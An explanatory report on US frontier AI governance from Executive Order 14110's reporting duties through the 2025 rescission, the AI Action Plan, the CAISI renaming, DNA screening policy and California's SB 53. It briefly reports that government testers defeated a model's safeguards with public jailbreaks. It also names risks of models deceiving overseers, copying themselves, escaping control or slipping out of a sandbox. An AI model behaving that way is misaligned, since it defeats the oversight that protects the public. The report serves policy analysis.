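# US frontier AI governance after the 2025 rescission of Executive Order 14110

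## What Executive Order 14110 required of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, orders, agreements and institutions through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Its first binding piece in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order covered subjects from hiring discrimination to the labeling of synthetic images, but a few paragraphs in section 4.2 required the companies training the largest models to tell the federal government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. This requirement lasted less than fifteen months, until Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

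A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum* (2024) quotes the Biden administration's definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. This definition is reasonable but awkward as a legal test, because a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will qualify. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, and both the order and the later state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

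These rules are meant to address catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI model contributes to mass death or injury or to very large damage. Each law defines it slightly differently. The usual examples are a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, one that finds and exploits weaknesses in a power grid's software, and one that escapes its developer's control. Biased hiring software is also harmful, but a different branch of law covers it.

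The legal instruments in this history differ mostly in who can undo them. A statute, passed by Congress or a state legislature, stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has force only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. An agency rule is harder to undo. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final text that binds companies much as a statute does, and it normally has to repeat that procedure to repeal the rule. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, which the government can enforce with little more than persuasion and publicity. Biden's frontier AI policy relied on a 1950 statute, an executive order, a draft rule and voluntary agreements with two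 companies, and Congress passed no new law for it.

### How a compute threshold works

Training a language model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform along the way, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

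operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

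Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10^13) would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, 2 percent over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. This rule of thumb is rough. Many large models process each token with only some of their parameters, and in those models only the parameters used count toward the estimate.

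Whether a run must be reported can also depend on how operations are counted. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. A developer who counted them as one would put the same run at 5.1 × 10^25 and conclude that it did not have to be reported.

### What section 4.2 covered

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president steer private industry toward national defense and collect information from it. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports.

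The duty applied to companies developing, "or demonstrating an intent to develop", potential "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is an arms control term for things with both civilian and military uses. A model met the definition if it was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

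These companies had to report on three subjects. The first was their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it. The second was the model weights: who owned them, who held them and how the company guarded them. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. The third was the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it as an adversary would. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies were to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on the use of tools to influence real or virtual events and on a model's ability to copy itself.

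Section 4.2 required companies to hand over the results of tests they had run, but it did not require them to run any. Nor did it let the Secretary of Commerce hold up a training run or a release. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, described a stronger requirement in an interview that Carrier Management (2024) carried. He said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release, and that "companies need to meet that bar." The order set no such bar. It gave the government information, and what officials could do with that information depended on other laws.

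No technical test for dangerous capabilities existed yet, so the order set provisional thresholds and directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace and update them. The Commerce Department proposed its own thresholds in September 2024, keeping some of the numbers and changing others.

| What triggered a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
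| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The same figure, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Machines in a single data center, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Networked at over 300 gigabits per second, capacity above 10^20, with no single-site condition |

Biological sequence data means the letters of DNA, RNA and proteins. Models trained on it are usually far smaller than chatbots, but the government feared they could be dangerous in their narrow field at a size where a chatbot would be trivial, so it set their threshold a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above the cluster threshold had to report its location and power, whether or not they trained models on it. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster with a capacity of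 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below that speed, so a few weeks is more realistic. The government was in effect asking where someone could train a frontier model within a month or so.

In Section 4.2, Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities. For these provisions he relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

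### The survey of January 2024 and the rule that never became final

On January 26, 2024, two days before the department's 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to the bureau's later draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). At an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the survey made companies share information "every time they train a new large language model", together with the safety data, but the order's threshold was much narrower. Stanford University's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government* reproduces her remarks.

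A year after the order was signed, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The number of developers that reported and the contents of their reports are not public. The Defense Production Act keeps such submissions confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. In September 2024, the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the reporting thresholds, and added that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. Much of what developers reported must therefore have concerned their plans, their hardware, and any tests they had run on models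 below the threshold.

A survey is a weak basis for a permanent reporting system. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) explained that under the Bureau of Industry and Security's existing regulations, nobody had to report anything until the bureau sent out a questionnaire. The bureau described its first survey as a pilot when it announced the proposed replacement in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

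Under the draft rule, published on September 11, 2024, a company would have had to email the bureau on a fixed date each quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a qualifying cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped out of scope would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. "Training" covered every stage at which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning after the main run.

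The bureau would have asked about the same topics as the order, plus "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. It presented this added category as a requirement of section 4.2, but the order lists only three items. The addition would have let officials ask about nearly anything.

The reporting rule never became final. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is still listed in the public record as a proposed rule, with a comment period that closed on October 11, 2024. That listing alone would be weak evidence, but three months later Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which rescinded the order the rule was meant to carry out (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial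 Intelligence*, 2026). Had the bureau finished in time, the new administration would have had to repeal the rule and explain why. Instead, the federal reporting system consisted of one round of questionnaires and whatever updates companies sent in.

### The AI Safety Institute and its first tests

Besides requiring reports, the administration created the US AI Safety Institute, which had no regulatory powers and could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo announced the institute around the time of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. It wrote guidance, ran tests and convened a consortium of about 280 members. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

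On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The commitments were voluntary, and Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

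The first results appeared on November 19, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The American and British institutes had tested the model and given Anthropic their findings before its release on October 22. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described it as the first time the two had shared results of parallel testing of this kind. The institutes ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. The methods ranged from question sets to "agent" tasks, in which the model gets software tools and works through a problem step by step. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed a month later and covered the same areas except safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and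 Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the cyber tests on o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

Each institute compared the new model with a handful of earlier ones, the "reference models":

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
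|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improvement of machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model performed much better than its predecessors, except that o1 solved three more cryptography challenges. In biology, both scored about as well as the reference models on multiple-choice research questions. The Claude model scored significantly below human experts in most cases, though access to bioinformatics software raised its score, sometimes above theirs.

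This kind of measurement was also still new. On the 40 American cyber challenges, the difference between 32.5 and 35 percent was one challenge. The institutes compared the same four reference models in December as in November, yet the best score among them rose from at most 36 percent to 46 percent on the British apprentice tasks and fell from 57 to 49 percent on the machine-learning test. A change of method may explain these swings, but they are as large as most of the gaps between models. The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools, and although they worked around its faults, a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

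The clearest result was that both institutes could bypass the Claude model's built-in safeguards. In the American institute's tests, publicly available "jailbreaks", inputs crafted to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, defeated the safeguards in most cases, and the British institute found that it could routinely get around them as well. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems. The institutes cautioned that such safeguards are only one of the measures against misuse and that this result alone could not establish how risky the model was. Anthropic had the findings before release, but the arrangement did not make release conditional on them.

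That autumn, the American institute joined its British and Singaporean counterparts in another testing exercise, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released. NIST's write-up states that the purpose was to learn how to run tests together, not to discover anything new about the model, and that the participants thought the benchmarks had lost some of their usefulness.

### The testing duties of October 2024

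On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which, like an executive order, is an instruction to agencies. It made the Commerce Department the main point of contact with private developers for voluntary, unclassified testing before release (Center for Health Security, 2024). The memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, malicious behavior that a model carries out on its own, and the automated development of other models with such abilities. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to take the finding to the developer and recommend what to do. The institute was also to report to the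 president at least once a year.

Agencies that held the relevant classified information were responsible for classified testing. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of cyberattack abilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, also had 120 days to begin building a similar capacity for nuclear and radiological risks, and the Energy Department had to finish its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Testing for chemical and biological weapons risks was further behind. The agencies concerned had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project.

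The 120 days from the signing ended on February 21, 2025, and the 180 days on April 22. The memorandum described a fairly serious federal testing system, but all of these testing deadlines fell after the change of president, so a different administration would have to run it.

### Objections at the time

The most developed legal objection was that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues this from the Act's text and history. The Act exists to secure supplies for "national defense", a term Congress defined and later widened to cover energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents have mostly used it to obtain physical goods. Truman and Eisenhower used it for defense materials, Ford for the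 Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump for ventilators during the pandemic. Mehra argues that requiring software companies to disclose test results addresses a speculative future threat and has no connection to producing or stockpiling anything. She also thinks Trump overstepped when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open.

In the draft rule, the bureau replied by citing the Act, which authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can supply for defense. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models will be available, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It said the government also needs to prepare for adversaries who use such models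 as weapons.

The bureau seems to have the better case on the narrow question. The power to gather information does not depend on a shortage, and Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly have drawn the disclosure duties from that provision. Several of the purposes she holds against those duties, such as labeling synthetic content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's opening statements of policy and have little to do with section 4.2. Her argument is harder to answer when applied to the draft rule. A study of an industry normally ends, but the rule called for quarterly reports on the safety of a commercial product, with no closing date and an open-ended heading for "other information". Those reports look a good deal like regulation. And if a maker comes under the Act because an enemy might misuse its product, it is hard to say which products the Act would not reach. The order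 was rescinded before any court ruled on the question.

The objection to compute thresholds is that they measure how much computation went into training a model rather than how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, smaller runs can match older, larger ones, so a fixed threshold covers a shrinking share of the models capable of a given harm. The bureau's own estimates lend this some support. If virtually no model in use in September 2024 was above 10^26 operations, the models the AI Safety Institute thought worth testing that autumn were quite possibly below the reporting threshold.

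The case for counting operations is mostly practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when it can't yet determine a model's dangerous abilities, and the government can learn of a run while there is still time to ask questions. The drafters also treated the number as provisional, backing it with a capability-based definition and requiring regular updates. It is unclear whether Commerce would have kept the threshold current, since its one revision left 10^26 unchanged.

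Another concern was the burden on newcomers. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all well-resourced, and to require about 5,000 hours of paperwork a year for all new respondents combined. Split among 15 companies, that is some 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is a trivial expense beside the cost of a training run on that scale, and it seems unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Timing is a stronger objection, because the duty covered planned training runs. A start-up raising money for its first very large run would have had to describe the project to the government up to six months before it began, under the same rules as OpenAI, with no product and perhaps no revenue. The bureau expected more companies to come into scope as the technology spread, and its only answer was that the Secretary would adjust the thresholds, which might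 exempt some of them.

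## The rescission and the AI Action Plan, January to July 2025

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked them, opens with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, and gives no specific reason for dropping the AI order. The AI order's requirement that companies report to the Commerce Department ended that day.

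Trump used the same order to start a review of every national security memorandum from the Biden years, including the October 2024 memorandum on testing frontier models. His National Security Advisor had 45 days, until March 6, to recommend which to rescind. The October 2024 memorandum's first testing deadlines fell on February 21, so agencies had to build tests while the White House was still deciding whether to keep requiring them.

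Three days later, Trump signed a second order, entirely about AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce an action plan. The advisers also had to identify any agency actions under the old order that were, or might be, obstacles to the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they were to grant every available exemption. The order named only two of these actions, both memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI, and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise them.

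| In place in January 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report training plans, weight security and red-team results | Ended January 20 |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Lost the order it was meant to carry out; never became final |
| Instruction to write rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Ended January 20 |
| Two budget office memoranda on agencies' own AI | Replaced in 2025 |
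| AI Safety Institute | Continued, with a new name from June 2025 |
| The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Neither January order canceled them |
| Screening of DNA orders as a condition of research grants | In doubt until November 2026 |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Under review from January 20 |

In the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), dated March 17, Trump formally notified Congress of the revocation, citing the emergency powers law on which Biden had based the cloud provisions. Neither of Trump's January orders affected the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting duty, so he could have reinstated the duty by signing another order.

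### The case for repeal, and the replies

In Executive Order 14179, Trump gave two reasons for removing Biden's AI policies: they held back innovation, and AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The concern about bias has no bearing on the reporting requirement in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. The concern about innovation might, but Trump's order doesn't explain what the requirement had stopped anyone from doing.

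Vice President JD Vance made the argument more fully at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later reproduced his warning that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." The worry about incumbents is reasonable, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for large and small companies. A large company hardly notices that cost and may welcome the obstacle to its rivals. But section 4.2 is a poor example, because the few companies it reached were mostly incumbents.

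The case against slowing AI companies rested mainly on competition with China. In the plan, the White House compared AI to the space race and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Marco Rubio, then Secretary of State and acting National Security Advisor, called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release. If this is right, the country could lose its lead through a delay that would be a nuisance in another industry, and the government should want strong evidence of danger before slowing American companies at all.

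Section 4.2 didn't slow developers, since it could not hold up a training run or a release. It did require companies to report how they guarded their model weights. Stealing weights is about the cheapest way for a rival state to catch up, so a government worried about China has more reason than most to want that information. The AI Action Plan evidently reflects the same worry, since it told defense and homeland security officials to help developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal employees, but only through collaboration.

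The better argument for repeal is that the order might have led to heavier regulation. In the plan, the White House wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which more or less concedes that the regime did not yet exist. The open-ended draft rule gives this argument some support. Some critics also disliked the rule's basic design. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to its compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The case for repeal depends largely on whether reporting is a first step toward licensing or a substitute for it. Without reporting, officials who know nothing about a company's models might well impose blunter measures in a crisis.

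The White House took public comments on the coming plan in March 2025, and several groups used them to defend the testing parts of Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argued that models with advanced biological or cyber abilities could severely harm national security, and that the AI Safety Institute had the expertise to keep the White House informed as the technology changed and could also examine foreign models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to have "AISI or its equivalent" develop tests for biosecurity vulnerabilities in models, and to keep the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. That wording suggests the center wasn't counting on the institute to survive under its old name.

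These arguments were shrewd for that audience because they rested on national security, but they are an incomplete defense of the old system. The reporting duty let the government learn of a large training run even if the developer did not want to cooperate, and voluntary testing cannot replace that.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute survived, but "safety" was dropped from its name. On June 3, 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, even though the institute had no regulatory powers. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee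 the same month that the center would stay within the agency.

The institute's tasks in late 2024 came mostly from its agreements with the two companies and from Biden's October memorandum. In its June statement, the department gave CAISI six tasks, which overlap with the old ones more than Lutnick's tone suggests.

| Task | AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Main contact for voluntary, unclassified testing before release | Main contact for testing and joint research |
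| Agreements | Access to major models before and after release; suggestions for safety improvements | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; no mention of access before release |
| Risks to test | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; malicious behavior a model carries out on its own; automated development of models with such abilities | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
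| After a dangerous finding | Take it to the developer and recommend what to do | No step stated |
| Foreign models | Published tests covered American models | Assess adversaries' systems for abilities, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Guidance | Guidance on testing and safety | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help with voluntary standards |
| Work abroad | Joint tests with Britain and Singapore | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |
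| Reports | To the president at least once a year | No duty stated |

Testing of American models for weapons and hacking risks continued nearly unchanged, but the June statement's list of risks no longer included the possibility that a model might cause harm on its own initiative. The words "such as" leave room for that risk, but "demonstrable" probably discourages including it, since loss of control was the least demonstrated of the risks in mid-2025. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. By October 2026, the center, renamed again, was publishing advice on AI agents that undermine their operators' controls.

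Observers of the institute disagreed about what the change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed it as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In an opinion piece published the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI was to hold systems to national security standards that would not limit innovators. A month later, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

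MacKenzie has the stronger evidence about the center's work, because its old and new tasks mostly match. Carvao is more persuasive about whom the center was supposed to serve. Neither could have known how much testing the center would later do, which mattered more than its mission statement.

### What the Action Plan asked for

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts 103 recommendations, most of them on adopting AI, building data centers and power plants, and selling American technology abroad. Lazzarotti notes in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that the plan introduces no new laws or regulatory mandates. *2025 AI Action Plan*, in the AGORA database, likewise classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. A recommendation affects a company only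 if an agency acts on it under a power the agency already has. For that reason, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* on the day of publication that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against the public record as of August 27, 2026. It found seven completed, 54 partly carried out, nine in progress and 33 that nobody outside the government could verify. The completed items are mostly documents, such as guidance and calls for proposals. Only a handful of recommendations bear on catastrophic risk, and their outcomes varied widely.

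**Evaluating frontier models.** The plan acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It added that because American models lead, the dangers found in them are a preview of what adversaries will have soon after, an argument that fits the race with China. CAISI was to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The partnership is voluntary, so this bound no company, but it publicly committed the administration to a job that many had expected it to drop. Bullock was especially pleased with this section. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, also supported it.

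By August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models. The Wilson Center considered evaluation a working government function but found no public evidence of how agencies used the results. When serious security problems arose in 2026, the administration sometimes acted outside the plan. In June, for example, it temporarily used export controls to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient a year on, but that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and unsettled the market.

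The plan came closest to imposing binding rules on biosecurity. Laboratories can order DNA by mail from companies that make it to order, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening means comparing each order with known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous sequence, but they would still need the physical molecule, so screening works even if the safeguards on every model fail. The White House recommended that all institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen, and that the government enforce the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

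The basic idea came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. Section 4.4(b) called for a screening framework and made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* from the Georgetown research center CSET. Sources conflict on whether that framework survived the rescission. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the administration dropped it in 2025 and promised a more enforceable replacement. The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that it still applied and that suppliers were still attesting to their own compliance.

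A third account, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026), fits better with the Wilson Center's. It described a tougher federal standard, due on October 13, 2026, that would require companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Companies would have no reason to worry about that deadline if the whole framework were dead. The government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to comply. The change matters for AI because NIST has warned that models might design dangerous sequences that current screening tools can't detect.

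On November 5, 2026, the White House released a replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires all recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, and it requires NIST to write the standards and tests for those suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, into October 2027. It puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

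*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what American biosecurity experts told *Science* about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT approved of the policy but pointed out that it exempts sequences under 50 base pairs and applies only to researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers new benchtop DNA synthesis machines but not those already in laboratories.

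The limit to federally funded research is the most serious of these gaps, since a person planning an attack is unlikely to have a government grant. The hope is that suppliers will screen every customer once they have to screen some. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access requirements may even spread the practice abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but a small one that sells nothing to federally funded laboratories has no such reason to screen, and closing that gap would take a statute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text of such a law already exists. ChinaTalk describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat,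 and a narrower one in the House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a letter in June calling for mandatory screening.

**Interpretability and control.** The White House conceded in the plan that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program would study interpretability (explaining a model's behavior from its inner workings), control systems that keep a model within set limits, and robustness against inputs crafted to make it fail. The White House said the aim was to make AI dependable enough for defense and other work where lives are at stake, but the same research would also help prevent a model from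 escaping human control.

A research program imposes no duties on developers, so the only question is whether it happened. Neither the Wilson Center's review nor GovCIO's *One Year Later* mentions it. *One Year Later* surveys programs that grew out of the plan, and nearly all of them concern adoption, research infrastructure or exports. This is weak evidence that the program didn't happen, since the agency could easily be funding such work under another name. If it is, the administration has given it little publicity.

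The AI Action Plan called for adding AI incidents to the government's existing procedures for responding to cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow when a system is compromised, and NIST would work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams. The plan did not propose that AI companies report incidents. In October 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers, which NIST presented as progress on the plan, according to ExecutiveGov. One of the practices is notifying the government, so reporting was still voluntary under federal policy fifteen months after the plan.

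The White House also wanted to use federal money to discourage state AI regulation. It wrote that AI-related funds should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". The budget office would work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding so that they considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limited the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

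The plan's recommendation on funding did not bind any state, and three weeks earlier the Senate had voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump strengthened the idea in December 2025 with an order that tied federal grants to a review to identify state laws to challenge, and the next month the Justice Department set up a task force to sue over them. But in July 2025 the White House had not defined either "burdensome" or "prudent", so a state legislator drafting a law on catastrophic risk that summer could not tell which the law would be considered or how much money was at stake.

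## California's SB 53, signed in September 2025

SB 53 was the second attempt at a frontier AI law by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His first, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local. It would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to do so killed people or damaged property.

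Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers the bill was meant to address were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in late September 2024. In his veto message, which KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This reads like an argument for a broader law, but the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models. Either he changed his mind or the bill's narrow scope was never his main objection.

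Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the report's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". It dropped SB 1047's liability rule, kill switch and compulsory audits. Dropping the audits is a little odd, because Senator Jerry McNerney's office later described independent evaluation as one of the group's primary recommendations.

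Legislators weakened SB 53 further in September 2025. According to the California State Assembly (2025) analysis of the late amendments, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois later enacted frontier AI laws.

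### Who and what the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

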